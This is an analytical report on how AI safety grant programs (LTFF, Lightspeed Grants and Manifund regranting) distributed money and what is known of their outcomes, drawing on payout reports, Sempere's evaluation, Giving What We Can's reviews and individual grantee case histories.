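- **Independent research** includes research projects by one person or a small team, even if an organization handles the money.

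Everything else, such as videos, meetups and conference travel, goes in the last row.

| Purpose | Grants | Money | Share of listed money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 74 | $2.79 million | 56% | $37,700 |
| Upskilling | 25 | $0.72 million | 14% | $28,800 |
| Organizations and programs | 15 | $0.96 million | 19% | $63,700 |
| Other | 15 | $0.53 million | 11% | $35,100 |

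The boundaries between these categories are debatable. The largest grant, $275,000 to an anonymous recipient for an interpretability research platform, counts here as independent research. If the recipient was an organization, research falls to 50% of the money and organizations rise to 25%. The line between research and upskilling is even less clear. About half of the upskilling money went to people who planned to learn and do research in the same few months. Counting them as researchers would raise research to 63% and cut upskilling to 7%. Most of the remaining upskilling money paid for university degrees.

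On any of these counts, independent research was the largest item. Training had been a much smaller part of the early 2019 round, in which one grant of $10,000, about 1% of the money, went to upskilling. Three unrestricted donations to established organizations made up 29% of the money. That round had only 21 grants, so one or two different decisions could have changed the percentages considerably.

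Counting only papers as successes would make most upskilling grants look like failures, even if the grantees used the money to qualify for research jobs, as LTFF hoped they would.

Many of the independent researchers were also less independent than the label suggests. At least 15 of the 74 research grants went to people starting, continuing or extending work from MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors. LTFF had also given MATS itself $316,000 in June 2022. If one of these researchers later did important work, selection by MATS, the mentor, the first months of training and the later stipend would all have contributed. The payout reports don't contain enough information to separate their effects.

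### Lightspeed's one round

Lightspeed Grants invited requests of any size from $5,000 to $5 million. It received about 600, totaling about $150 million at the default size and $350 million at the maximum. Habryka judged that $15–20 million of these requests met the standard he had used at LTFF and in earlier SFF rounds, and he thought he would have found another $5–10 million with more time. He expected Lightspeed to distribute $5–10 million.

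Lightspeed's final recommendations totaled $9.62 million for 95 recipients, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which published them alongside its own. About one in six requests therefore succeeded at least in part, but the recipients got only about 6% of the money all applicants had requested at the default size.

The grants were larger than LTFF's, with an average of about $101,000 and a median of about $55,000. Seventeen recipients got more than $200,000 each, and together they received 55% of the money. Several were research organizations or training programs with staff to pay. LTFF itself received $197,659 to regrant, so adding the two programs' totals would count some money twice.

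Lightspeed allocated the money in two installments. The first was about $5.7 million, close to the original $5 million budget, and the second added nearly $4 million. Twenty-seven recipients appear only in the second installment. These are roughly the people Lightspeed would have left out if it had kept to its first budget, though some had already received speculation grants. As with LTFF's weaker 2022 grants, someone could compare these recipients' later work with that of the recipients in the first installment.

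The published list is a poor starting point for finding out what became of the grants. For 68 of the 95 recipients, the purpose column contains only a note that a Lightspeed announcement would give the purpose. No such announcement seems to have appeared, and no published follow-up of the recipients has been found. For many grants, the public record consists of a surname, two or three words about the subject and the amount.

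### Where Manifund's regrantors sent their money

Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public dashboard, lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors up to June 2026. They total $5.1 million and support 201 projects. The average grant is about $15,400, but the average project has received about $25,400 because several regrantors often support the same project.

In the 2025 cycle, which ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. Half of the grants were for about $6,000 or less. Many paid for small, specific things, such as a student's trip to present a paper. But eight projects received $1.11 million, or more than half of the money:

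| Project | From regrantors | Number of regrantors | Type of recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, research on the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 | Organization |
| Lyptus Research, an AI safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 | New organization |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | Organization |
| Apart Research, research events and training | $115,000 | 4 | Organization |
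| A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 | Filmmakers |
| AI Digest, explainers and demonstrations of AI | $97,000 | 4 | Organization |
| Research on how AI systems might deal with others they can't communicate with | $80,000 | 3 | Research team |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | Training program |

The five organizations took 43% of the cycle's money, which differs from the usual picture of a regrantor finding someone whom foundations have overlooked. Some of the small grants fit that picture, and the one to Lyptus may too, since a single regrantor gave the whole $150,000 to an early-stage group. Forethought fits less well, because five regrantors supported it and the largest donor among them, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, wrote that he had asked it to apply.

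Marius Hobbhahn, a regrantor, gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone. He said he had meant to fund individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their developers, but he thought Lightcone's conference venue was worth supporting. His explanation suggests that the money may have ended up with organizations because regrantors find it easier to give a large sum to an organization they already admire than to find five individuals who each need $5,000.

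If organizations such as Forethought or Lightcone do important work in the next few years, that will be weak evidence that regrantors can spot unproven people. Testing that ability would require leaving out the largest recipients and following the small grants to individuals, which account for much less of the money.

### Results are mostly missing

The programs recorded their reasons when they made the grants but seldom went back to record the results. In its 2019 report, LTFF gave reasons for all 21 grants and said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would assess the work of three grantees, but the report came out before there was any work to assess.

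As the number of grants grew, the explanations became shorter. In late 2021, the managers blamed the volume of grants and their limited time, and said most future grants would get one sentence. The last report has longer accounts of seven grants, only three of which include a paragraph on outcomes. Zhang and colleagues warn that the highlighted grants are unlikely to represent the average grant. The 2022–2023 report adds later comments to a few grants, but the manager responsible for one workshop grant wrote that he had not yet reviewed the outcome.

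The lists still give some evidence of which projects survived, because a project that keeps winning grants has kept going. One example is PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings people from other sciences into AI safety. LTFF gave it $305,000 in late 2021, $180,200 in June 2022 and $103,822 in March 2024. SFF recommended $186,000 for it in 2023, and a Manifund regrantor gave it $25,000 in December 2025. It was therefore still operating and raising money four years after the first of these grants. The payments don't show how good the fellowship is, or what would have happened if LTFF had refused the first request. Credit is also hard to assign, because all three funders could count the fellowship as a success.

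The number of grants also overstates how many separate people and projects were funded. At least five people appear twice in LTFF's last report, which covers only 11 months. In two other cases, two grants to different people paid for a single project. The success rate per grant could therefore differ noticeably from the rate per person.

Anonymous recipients are the biggest obstacle to tracing outcomes. In the last report, 25 grantees who received $790,251 asked LTFF to withhold their names, and another 13, who received $529,819, asked it to leave out their grants. Together they received about 25% of the money paid. The true share may be 29%, because the 25 anonymous entries add up to about $1.01 million rather than $790,251. In the report before that, 52 grantees who received $1.41 million, about 12% of the money, had asked LTFF not to publish reports on their grants.

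Some of this secrecy is justified. A grantee may have a personal reason for privacy or may be studying a danger that it would be unwise to publicize, such as a weakness in biosecurity. But Zhang had become slightly more skeptical of anonymous grants and suspected that some people asked for anonymity just because having a public funding source can be annoying. At least one other manager disagreed with this change.

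The unpublished grants may differ from the published ones. When a reader of the last report asked why it had so few policy grants, an LTFF representative replied that the fund received few policy applications and that its association with effective altruism made it difficult to publicize the policy grants it did make. The public list may therefore underrepresent policy work.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone traced the other 103 grants in the last report and found that five had led to lasting work, a rate of 4.9%. If none of the 38 hidden grants succeeded, the rate for the whole program would be 3.5%. If 10% of them succeeded, it would be 6.2%. For the program to break even, each success would have to be worth about 75% more at the 3.5% rate than at the 6.2% rate.

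LTFF appears to have published no payout report for any period after March 2024. Later that year, it described some fictionalized borderline decisions. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* puts the remaining balance at about $3.7 million but does not list grants. The two payout reports covering January 2022 to March 2024 account for about half of the nearly $35 million that EA Funds reports as LTFF's lifetime total.

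The public grants database that EA Funds maintains may include later data. Longterm Wiki, an independent site that checks claims about grants against source data, lists an undated LTFF grant for work on technical safety standards that doesn't appear in the last report. A fuller list would let someone draw a random sample of grants from the fund's later years, but they would still have to find out separately what each grantee went on to do.

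## What outside evaluators found

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, published in 2021 by the researcher Nuño Sempere, covers what became of the people and projects that LTFF funded in November 2018 and April 2019. These grants were more speculative than those in LTFF's first two rounds, which had gone mostly to established organizations with little explanation. LTFF had also given written reasons for the later grants, and the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

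Sempere worked mostly alone and aimed to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He searched for each grantee on Google and on two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, partly to see how much he could learn from public information. He then rated each grant against what LTFF had expected of it.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
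| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,900 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. So he had no verdict on 11 of the 28 grants. The success rate, which counts the first two rows of the table as successes, depends heavily on what one assumes about those 11.

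| Assumption | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| The six unknown grants all failed | 48% | 41% |
| Leave the unknown grants out | 65% | 63% |
| The six unknown grants all succeeded | 74% | 76% |
| The unknown and left-out grants all failed | 39% | 33% |
| The unknown and left-out grants all succeeded | 79% | 81% |

Sempere himself put the success rate at 30–40%, which he found "intuitively disappointing." He doesn't explain how he got that range. It fits the most pessimistic row, where all 11 missing grants are counted as failures, but it may have been a rough impression.

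That row is probably too harsh. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He doesn't say how many of the six this applied to. The six averaged $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the 17 he could judge, so a donor would have the most reason to ask about them.

### Success against expectations

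Even 39% is far above the 5% or 10% success rates in the break-even calculations for hits-based giving, but Sempere was measuring something much easier to achieve. He said he judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose LTFF had given for it, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. A workshop that took place and went reasonably well would count as a success, even if it was worth less than $1 million.

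LTFF's purposes in making grants also varied widely. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), which explains the fund's April 2019 grants, describes a grant to Ought, a nonprofit trying to apply alignment ideas to real problems. LTFF wanted to help Ought rely less on the two sources that supplied almost all its money. It had also funded Ought in the previous round, partly to show what kind of organization it was likely to support in future. A grant could achieve either purpose without producing new research.

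Sempere published two full assessments, which show how he applied the standard. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for his AI safety videos. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views when LTFF made the grant, and the nine he released over the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, though two grants divided by 963,000 views comes to about 8 cents. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from Patreon and probably some advertising income, so LTFF couldn't take all the credit, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected.

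Views are only a proxy for what LTFF wanted, though. Sempere says the main question is whether the videos produce researchers, donors or broader social change, and that this is hard to measure. The channel might also have grown without the grant.

The other assessment covered a $50,000 grant for Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. According to its organizer, the grant kept Kocherga going until 2020, when it began to support itself. It then moved online, with 8–12 events and 100–120 registrations a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. He doesn't read Russian and had to rely largely on the organizer's account. He thought the case for the hub's impact was about the same as it had been three years earlier, so it remained uncertain whether the hub had done much good.

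Neither of these grants was really exploratory. LTFF could see what it was paying for because Miles already had an audience and Kocherga was already running.

### What the ratings say about risk

Sempere thought a low success rate might mean that LTFF was taking about the right amount of risk, while one reader of the evaluation thought the results were so good that LTFF must be taking too little. Another reader set aside the unknown grants and found that six of the rest did better than expected, five did about as expected and six did worse. This suggested to them that LTFF's managers had a realistic idea of how their grants would turn out.

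The ratings can't settle this because they don't measure how large each success was. One reader pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99% of the value in Sempere's sample, and that it might even be one he rated below expectations. Sempere agreed that he would have liked more categories, and said leaving out total value was one of the things he liked least about the evaluation.

The word "expected" is also a problem here. Suppose a manager funds someone who has a 10% chance of doing something very important and a 90% chance of producing nothing. Producing nothing is the most likely result, so it would hardly be a surprise, but a reviewer who checks whether the grant achieved its purpose will record it as a failure. A fund that made only grants like this would look bad in Sempere's table even if it had judged them perfectly.

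### Who did well

Sempere found that grantees who already had experience with the work they proposed did significantly better. Someone involved in the project who had read the unpublished assessments had the same impression, and distinguished people who had already produced something valuable from people who merely seemed prestigious. Sempere suggested a model in which people work on an idea for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later. He said this has tradeoffs but didn't specify them. One is presumably that only people with savings or spare time can start.

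The most useful finding in Sempere's evaluation for anyone deciding whether to fund beginners is that people with a track record did better relative to expectations than people without one. But he didn't publish success rates for the two groups, and a quick search is more likely to find the successes of people with a record because they usually have a larger presence online. The finding is also harder to interpret because he rated grants against expectations. If LTFF's managers already expected more from experienced people, and those people still did better relative to expectations, then the managers had been giving experience too little weight.

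In reply to questions, Sempere added a few more comparisons:

- Individuals did better than organizations, although there were few organizations.
- Most individuals with a research direction did visibly well. Those who didn't seemed to have vaguer plans, but he admitted that he might be calling the plans vague because they had failed.
- Grants for conferences and workshops generally delivered what they promised.
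- Only one grant was for upskilling.

The second point is the closest he comes to a result for independent researchers, and it is encouraging. But it isn't a success rate for AI safety researchers, because the sample also includes a video maker, a community hub, event organizers and others, and he didn't publish the researchers' results separately. The sample also has only one upskilling grant, which is too few to judge much about a kind of grant that LTFF later made often.

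Commenters objected that the LTFF of 2018 was quite different from the LTFF of 2021, and Sempere accepted that it was unclear how far his results would generalize. The fund kept changing. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, at least five managers left during Asya Bergal's time there, including three who had joined after her. The share of applications that LTFF funded rose from 16% in 2020 to 30% in the year to March 2023. The later applications may have been better, or the fund may have accepted weaker ones because it had more money. A success rate from 2019 could therefore be too high or too low for 2022, and 23 grants are too few for a precise rate even for the rounds Sempere studied.

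### The case for keeping failures private

Sempere wrote an assessment of every grant in his table but published only the two described above. He thought some grantees would find a public evaluation unfair or stressful, or would want to be left alone. A researcher who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and a public verdict could make that worse and lead others to treat them poorly. He believed most of those who failed had taken a risky bet that was worth taking, and had not acted in bad faith. His ratings were also speculative, and a mistaken one would hurt the grantee most.

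A strong argument against naming grantees is that someone who accepts $30,000 to try an idea for six months has not agreed to have a stranger grade the result online. If researchers thought this might happen, some of the more adventurous ones might not apply, and LTFF would lose the people it wanted to attract.

Sempere recognized that publishing his assessments would help the community understand how LTFF worked in those years. It would also let readers check his judgment. Only a small group can now tell whether they would have called the same three grants unsuccessful. Both assessments that Sempere did publish were favorable, and readers will mostly see successes if evaluators publish assessments only of people who agree to it.

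There are ways to publish more and still protect people. Sempere shared the full document with some of LTFF's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful, so private evaluations can still improve decisions. One 2019 grantee publicly agreed to let him post their assessment. LTFF could also have asked applicants for permission in advance, when nobody knew how the project would turn out. Evaluators could publish success rates by type of grant, without names, but they would need a larger sample. LTFF had already published its list of grants, so readers could have guessed whose projects they were if Sempere had reported that two of the three failures were in one small category.

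### A failed grant in public

In 2024, the funder discussed one unsuccessful grant publicly after a forum post, *Review of past grants*, picked it out of EA Funds' database. The $100,000 LTFF grant, made in July 2022, went to a small company to make a video game about the stop button problem, which is the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, there was little to show for it.

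The manager who had evaluated the application replied that the company didn't seem to have done much with the money, though it might still publish something. He therefore considered the grant bad in retrospect, and said this was the usual outcome for early-stage projects of this kind. LTFF had made the grant when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find, and he probably wouldn't make it again. An EA Funds representative believed the company had put in the hours it promised.

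According to the post, there were numerous other cases, many of them worse, including independent researchers whose proposals hadn't led to published papers. These examples don't give a failure rate, because the author went looking for unexpected results. Papers are also a poor test for a field where much of the work appears on forums. But a manager's plain statement that a particular grant failed is useful, and such statements are rare in LTFF's own reports.

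Even if the game had been finished, people might have disagreed about its effect, as commenters did about an earlier game in which the player runs an AI that makes paperclips. More than 450,000 people played that game in its first 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone to work on AI safety because of it and saw almost no traceable long-term effect. Another knew several people who had first met ideas about AI safety through the game, and guessed that it had been worth over $100,000. The second commenter said that measuring its influence would take a proper survey.

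The discussion also showed that LTFF knew more about its grantees than its payout reports suggest. According to *Review of past grants*, grantees had to send progress reports every six months, and the managers used these reports when someone applied again. LTFF could have started its own review with much better information than Sempere had. One commenter, who had looked into the subject in 2022, said EA Funds had received about $50 million and had never published an assessment of grants after they were made. That commenter hadn't heard of Sempere's evaluation until another reader pointed it out.

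Cost was the usual explanation for not doing more evaluation. One commenter thought LTFF could reasonably spend 2–8% of its budget on evaluation but doubted that donors would like it. At 2%, an average grant of about $37,400 would pay for about $750 of follow-up, or 15 hours at $50 an hour. That is several times longer than LTFF's managers had for each application, and should be enough to read a grantee's reports, talk to them and ask someone in the field about the work. A cheaper suggestion was to email grantees a form showing what they had promised, ask how it went and check a random sample of the answers.

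### Giving What We Can's evaluation

In the same discussion, LTFF's manager told donors not to expect analysis like that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and wrote that anyone who wanted that level of rigor should not give to LTFF. Some donors had reason to be surprised, because six months earlier Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, had put LTFF on its list of top-rated funds alongside GiveWell's.

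That recommendation came from a project to evaluate organizations that recommend charities and make grants. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* describes the method. Researchers asked each organization for information, identified the questions that would determine whether to rely on the organization, checked those questions with it, and investigated until they felt able to justify a decision. They spent about 10 working days on each organization, including planning and correspondence.

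Giving What We Can gave three reasons for recommending LTFF in its published summary. LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, it could use much more money, and the researchers knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. They also found two serious weaknesses. LTFF needed to record more and better reasoning about its grants, from a wider range of perspectives, and to answer applicants faster. They attributed both weaknesses mainly to the growth in applications, which LTFF's managers had struggled to keep up with.

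None of the three reasons concerns what earlier grantees did with their grants. The recommendation is evidence that sensible outsiders thought LTFF made decisions in a reasonable way, but it doesn't show how many of those decisions worked out. The first weakness makes that harder to learn, because a reviewer can't compare results with the original reasoning if the managers never wrote it down.

The researchers acknowledged several limits to their work. They had conflicts of interest, because Giving What We Can and EA Funds were both projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. They could see only some of the relevant information, because LTFF had not been set up for outside evaluation. They also lacked expertise in the field and had little input from people who had it. Giving What We Can replied to concerns about the shared legal entity by pointing to the faults it had found. Its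 approval was not automatic, since it turned down another well-known evaluator, Animal Charity Evaluators, in the same year.

"Top-rated" was a fairly modest claim. Giving What We Can had decided to examine only two organizations in each area, and the other one here was Longview Philanthropy, which ran the Emerging Challenges Fund. Both passed. The companion report, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), explains that the researchers had first described their standard as reliably finding the most cost-effective opportunities. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet that standard. The researchers had meant that none of the other options they had evaluated was clearly better.

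That report also compares the two funds. Longview's fund made fewer and larger grants, mostly to organizations, and could spend more time on each. Its processes had less room for improvement than LTFF's, although Townsend did not think this meant its grants did more good per dollar. LTFF was more likely to fund projects that nobody else would have paid for, but this was a general judgment and not a measurement.

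The researchers couldn't tell whether LTFF or Longview's fund made better use of an extra dollar, so they split the money in their own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the two. Townsend had suspected that some of LTFF's small grants might be more cost-effective than Longview's typical grant, but he no longer thought so after studying both funds. This is mildly discouraging for supporters of small grants, though Townsend was not a neutral judge, because Giving What We Can had helped create Longview's fund and had written its public reports.

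A donor later complained that the recommendations had made LTFF seem comparable to GiveWell. The LTFF evaluator, who had by then left Giving What We Can, replied that the aim was to help donors do the most expected good according to their own worldview, which could mean giving to a fund whose evaluations were weaker than GiveWell's. That aim is reasonable and consistent with hits-based giving, but a donor who sees two funds on the same list will naturally assume that the evidence for them is similar.

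### After 2023

Giving What We Can (2025) listed LTFF among its next priorities for evaluation because the last evaluation was already two years old, but EA Funds closed LTFF before a new one took place. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), also by Giving What We Can, says that Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund as well, so both of Giving What We Can's recommendations in this area are ending. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements for evaluation in 2026, but only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready.

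EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, a successor to LTFF, in August 2026. It makes grants to individuals and new projects, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. Giving What We Can says on its page about the new fund, *Effective Altruism Funds*, that the 2023 evaluation doesn't carry over, because the fund has new full-time managers and a somewhat different remit. Donors can give to the fund through Giving What We Can's website, but it isn't one of the organization's recommended funds.

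Giving What We Can counts it as a positive sign that LTFF's managers passed about $1 million to the new team when they could have granted it themselves. The decision shows some confidence in the team from people who know the work well. But it is weak evidence about the quality of future grants, because the managers were winding down and had to spend the money somewhere.

EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the new fund, probably in early 2027. The oldest grants will be only a few months old by then, so the evaluators can examine how the fund chooses grantees but will learn very little about what the grantees achieve. It will be the second half of 2028 before the first grants reach the two-year mark that Sempere used.

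## Case histories published by the funders

Manifund and LTFF have published accounts of individual grants that name the grantees and describe what they did next. Some accounts cover three years, long enough to see whether the work lasted. But the funders chose which grants to write about. Manifund (2026) published its list of best regrants in an appeal for donations, after asking an AI tool, Claude Cowork, to rank all its regrants in retrospect.

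### Timaeus

In mid-2023, Jesse Hoogland, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and two colleagues asked for six months' funding to find out whether developmental interpretability was a workable way to study AI models. They wanted to watch structure form inside a neural network during training and test whether it forms in sudden steps. Their application on Manifund listed no other funding, although they had similar requests pending with Lightspeed and SFF.

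Four regrantors gave them $143,200. The main one, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson 2025) describes this as the ideal use of regranting, because donors could recognize Hubinger's expertise but didn't have his knowledge of Hoogland.

The team launched an organization, Timaeus, in October 2023, and SFF gave it $455,000 later that fall. Coefficient Giving added grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In 2026, Timaeus merged with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to form Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

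Hoogland's own reports support most of this story. The team finished the two main analyses it had promised and published papers on both, but one planned step, sorting a model's weights by their role in each transition, remained. He called the project a major success. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who had no stake in the grant, reviewed the post that introduced the idea, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), and ranked the idea among the most interesting research agendas in the field.

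A second Manifund application went less smoothly. In his final report on it, Hoogland (2026) says that the team asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. It had planned four projects:

- Work on a new kind of model evaluation fed into a later paper, but the team never published the main study. An earlier update had said that this study was on track to finish by March 2025.
- The team did not build its planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off. Other researchers completed a similar project successfully.
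- Work on deceptive alignment led to a position paper and further research that continues.
- The team did not start a project on tricking models with very long prompts, though it later studied related questions.

The second grant had a mixed result, which is ordinary for research. Other funders paid for most of Timaeus's work in this period, and the plans changed as the research developed, so it was not a serious failure. Manifund counts this team as its greatest success, but the same result from an unknown team would not have been listed as a hit.

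### Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia

Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when he received a $25,000 regrant in July 2023. His profile on the site also lists a second donation of $25,000 and several small ones, for a total of $51,400. He planned to study small models that learn from records of an agent's past behavior, to find out how they represent goals.

After about four months, he reported on Manifund's site that the work had gone more slowly than he expected and that other people's progress had made some of it redundant. He did not feel he could claim that it had done much for alignment. With his funders' agreement, he switched to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. He built a software library for training them, and later released the code along with a set of trained autoencoders for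 GPT-2 Small, a small language model.

According to Manifund, Bloom's library, SAE Lens, became a widely used research tool. He worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, an interpretability project, and now leads work on model transparency at AISI.

Judged against its original plan after four months, Bloom's grant would probably have looked disappointing. It turned out to be valuable because it left him free to abandon that plan. By then, however, he was working under Neel Nanda at MATS, and Lightspeed had promised him another six months of funding. His regrantors, his mentor and his later funder all deserve some of the credit for what followed. The original project also cost more than Manifund's account suggests, because LTFF had paid another researcher, Jay Bailey, $50,000 to work on it.

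Neuronpedia changed direction even more. It began as an online game in which players read text that activated a neuron in a language model and tried to explain what the neuron was responding to. Austin Chen gave its founder, Johnny Lin, $2,500 in July 2023 for work Lin had already done.

Chen explained his decision in the comments on Neuronpedia's funding page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. He admired the website, thought work of that quality would normally cost $10,000–20,000, and wanted more people like Lin to work on AI safety. He had very little idea whether the game would help technical research. Another commenter couldn't see how naming neurons would be useful at all.

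Lin thanked Manifund for being his first donor, but another funder approved $25,000 at about the same time, ten times what Manifund gave. When a three-month grant from an EA fund was about to run out, Neuronpedia was ready for public release, and Lin had spent some of his own money to keep it online. Players had written more than 3,000 explanations, over half of which scored higher than GPT-4's on an automated test.

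Lin then dropped the game and, with Bloom's help, rebuilt the site as a reference tool for researchers who use sparse autoencoders. He had spent all his grants by February 2024 and paid the costs himself until LTFF funded the project. Manifund reports that DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's tools.

Chen later called this one of the most prescient grants he had made. He was right about Lin, but the product he saw was not the one that succeeded. This fits Manifund's advice to back people more than projects. Because the grant was retroactive, it can't have caused the work it paid for. It may have encouraged Lin or drawn other funders' attention to him, but the $25,000 he received from elsewhere probably did more to keep him working.

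### Rob Long

In October 2023, the regrantor Joel Becker paid Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research into whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Long would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. In his final report, which Manifund quotes, he called the grant "absolutely clutch." About a year later, according to Manifund, he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. Anthropic also commissioned Eleos to carry out a welfare evaluation of Claude Opus 4, the first that a developer had officially commissioned for a frontier model.

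This was a small sum for such a large result, but Becker already considered Long one of the world's leading experts on AI consciousness and knew he had good contacts at AI companies. Becker was exasperated that someone in that position was unsure whether to ask for a desk and access to models. A foundation that waited for applications might never have heard about the problem, so the case supports the claim that regrantors notice things foundations miss. It is much weaker evidence of whether they can spot unproven people. Manifund also doesn't say how Long supported himself between the five weeks and the founding of Eleos, and whoever paid for those months may have mattered more than this grant.

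Manifund's list of hits also includes grants that did not go to independent safety researchers. Its regrantors gave about $38,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology that grew from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000. They gave $190,000 to a team developing WMDP, a test of whether AI models know hazardous information, and $335,000 to Apollo Research, which already had $2 million from other funders.

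### Three LTFF grants

Zhang and colleagues describe the results of a few LTFF grants less triumphantly. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 toward a master's degree at Stanford so that he could work on technical problems in AI governance. LTFF's managers were unsure about his proposed research and about the value of master's degrees in general. The grant let him study and do research without taking part-time jobs. He published several papers, four of the six PhD programs he applied to accepted him, and he finished three months early without needing all the money. This is about as clear a success as an upskilling grant could be expected to produce after a year, though admission to a PhD program is only a step toward lasting work.

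Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical AI safety project, which tested whether a model trained to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on hard ones. In his published paper, he found that it generally won't, even when the model is probably capable of answering correctly. Because the grant was so small and specific, a reader can check in a few minutes whether it achieved its purpose.

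The value of a $40,000 grant to Logan Smith is harder to judge. Smith was one of the independent researchers working on sparse autoencoders, and Zhang considered their research and similar work at Anthropic among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed. Both groups had published at about the same time, but this researcher thought only Anthropic's work gave enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found the argument plausible and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it.

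LTFF chose this grant as a highlight but couldn't say how valuable the research was, even after it was finished. Anthropic's involvement also makes the counterfactual effect look smaller, because the field would have had sparse autoencoders without LTFF. The grants may instead have helped by training researchers. Zhang believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers LTFF had paid to work on the technique.

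### Three regrants that Manifund considered a poor fit

Jesse Richardson had recently joined Manifund when he reviewed its earlier regrants in 2025, and he described his opinions as low-confidence. He picked three he liked and three he thought were a poor fit for the program. The three he liked were the grants to Timaeus, ChinaTalk and Gavin Leech, who received $9,000 from two regrantors for a survey of AI safety research. Richardson admitted that the survey attracted less attention than he had hoped, and Nanda, one of the two regrantors, thought less of the grant than Richardson did.

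The three poor fits cost $550,000 in total, compared with about $189,000 for the three favorites.

**Epoch AI.** Leopold Aschenbrenner gave this research organization $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. The details were confidential, so other funders could not learn from the grant or decide whether to add to it. Richardson would have preferred smaller grants spread across more projects, and noted that Epoch already had money from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Aschenbrenner had pointed out when he made the grant that this money did not cover the benchmark project, but Richardson wondered whether that meant Epoch and its funders thought the project less valuable. Richardson also feared the benchmark could speed up the development of more capable AI, because developers can use hard test questions as a training signal. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch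 benchmark and had sole access to most of it.

**AI Frontiers.** Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, where he was executive director. He also became the publication's editor-in-chief. Richardson was impressed by the first articles and thought the money well spent. But he objected that donors to a regranting program were paying for Hendrycks's judgment of other people's work, and that a donor who admired the center could have given to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example, saying that AI Frontiers had been public for only two weeks and that his similar grant to WMDP had had more time to show its merits.

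**SaferAI.** Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organization, in February 2025. Richardson worried that its leaders lacked the experience to manage its rapid growth, in which case more money alone would not help much. SaferAI also had other funders. Gleave stood by the grant, saying that SaferAI was one of very few AI policy organizations to have had any influence in the EU, and the only one he could think of in France. It also couldn't accept money from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder.

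Gleave's reply is convincing on the point that matters most to regranting, because a small funder might make a difference to an organization that can't use the main source of money. Hendrycks was right that two weeks was too soon to judge the results, but Richardson's objection wasn't about results. The Epoch grant is the most worrying of the three, because secrecy prevented Richardson, and still prevents anyone else, from assessing the possible harm.

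None of these is a documented failure. Chen added that the organizations deserved support and that Manifund was asking only whether regranting was the right way to provide it. He saw a common pattern in which a single, extremely busy regrantor made a large grant to an established organization with plenty of money.

That pattern is a poor guide to which grants Manifund later celebrated. WMDP received a large grant from a single busy regrantor, and Apollo received an even larger one when it already had substantial funding, yet both are on the 2026 list of hits. Chen's warning signs may still help identify projects that would have succeeded without Manifund.

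### The 53-fold return

Manifund (2026) also estimated what its early grant to Timaeus would be worth if donors received shares, as investors do. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Resolution raised $160 million in 2026, and Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. The regrantors' $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million at the same multiple. That is more than the $5.2 million total cost of Manifund's regranting program, so Manifund concluded that this one grant had paid for all the others.

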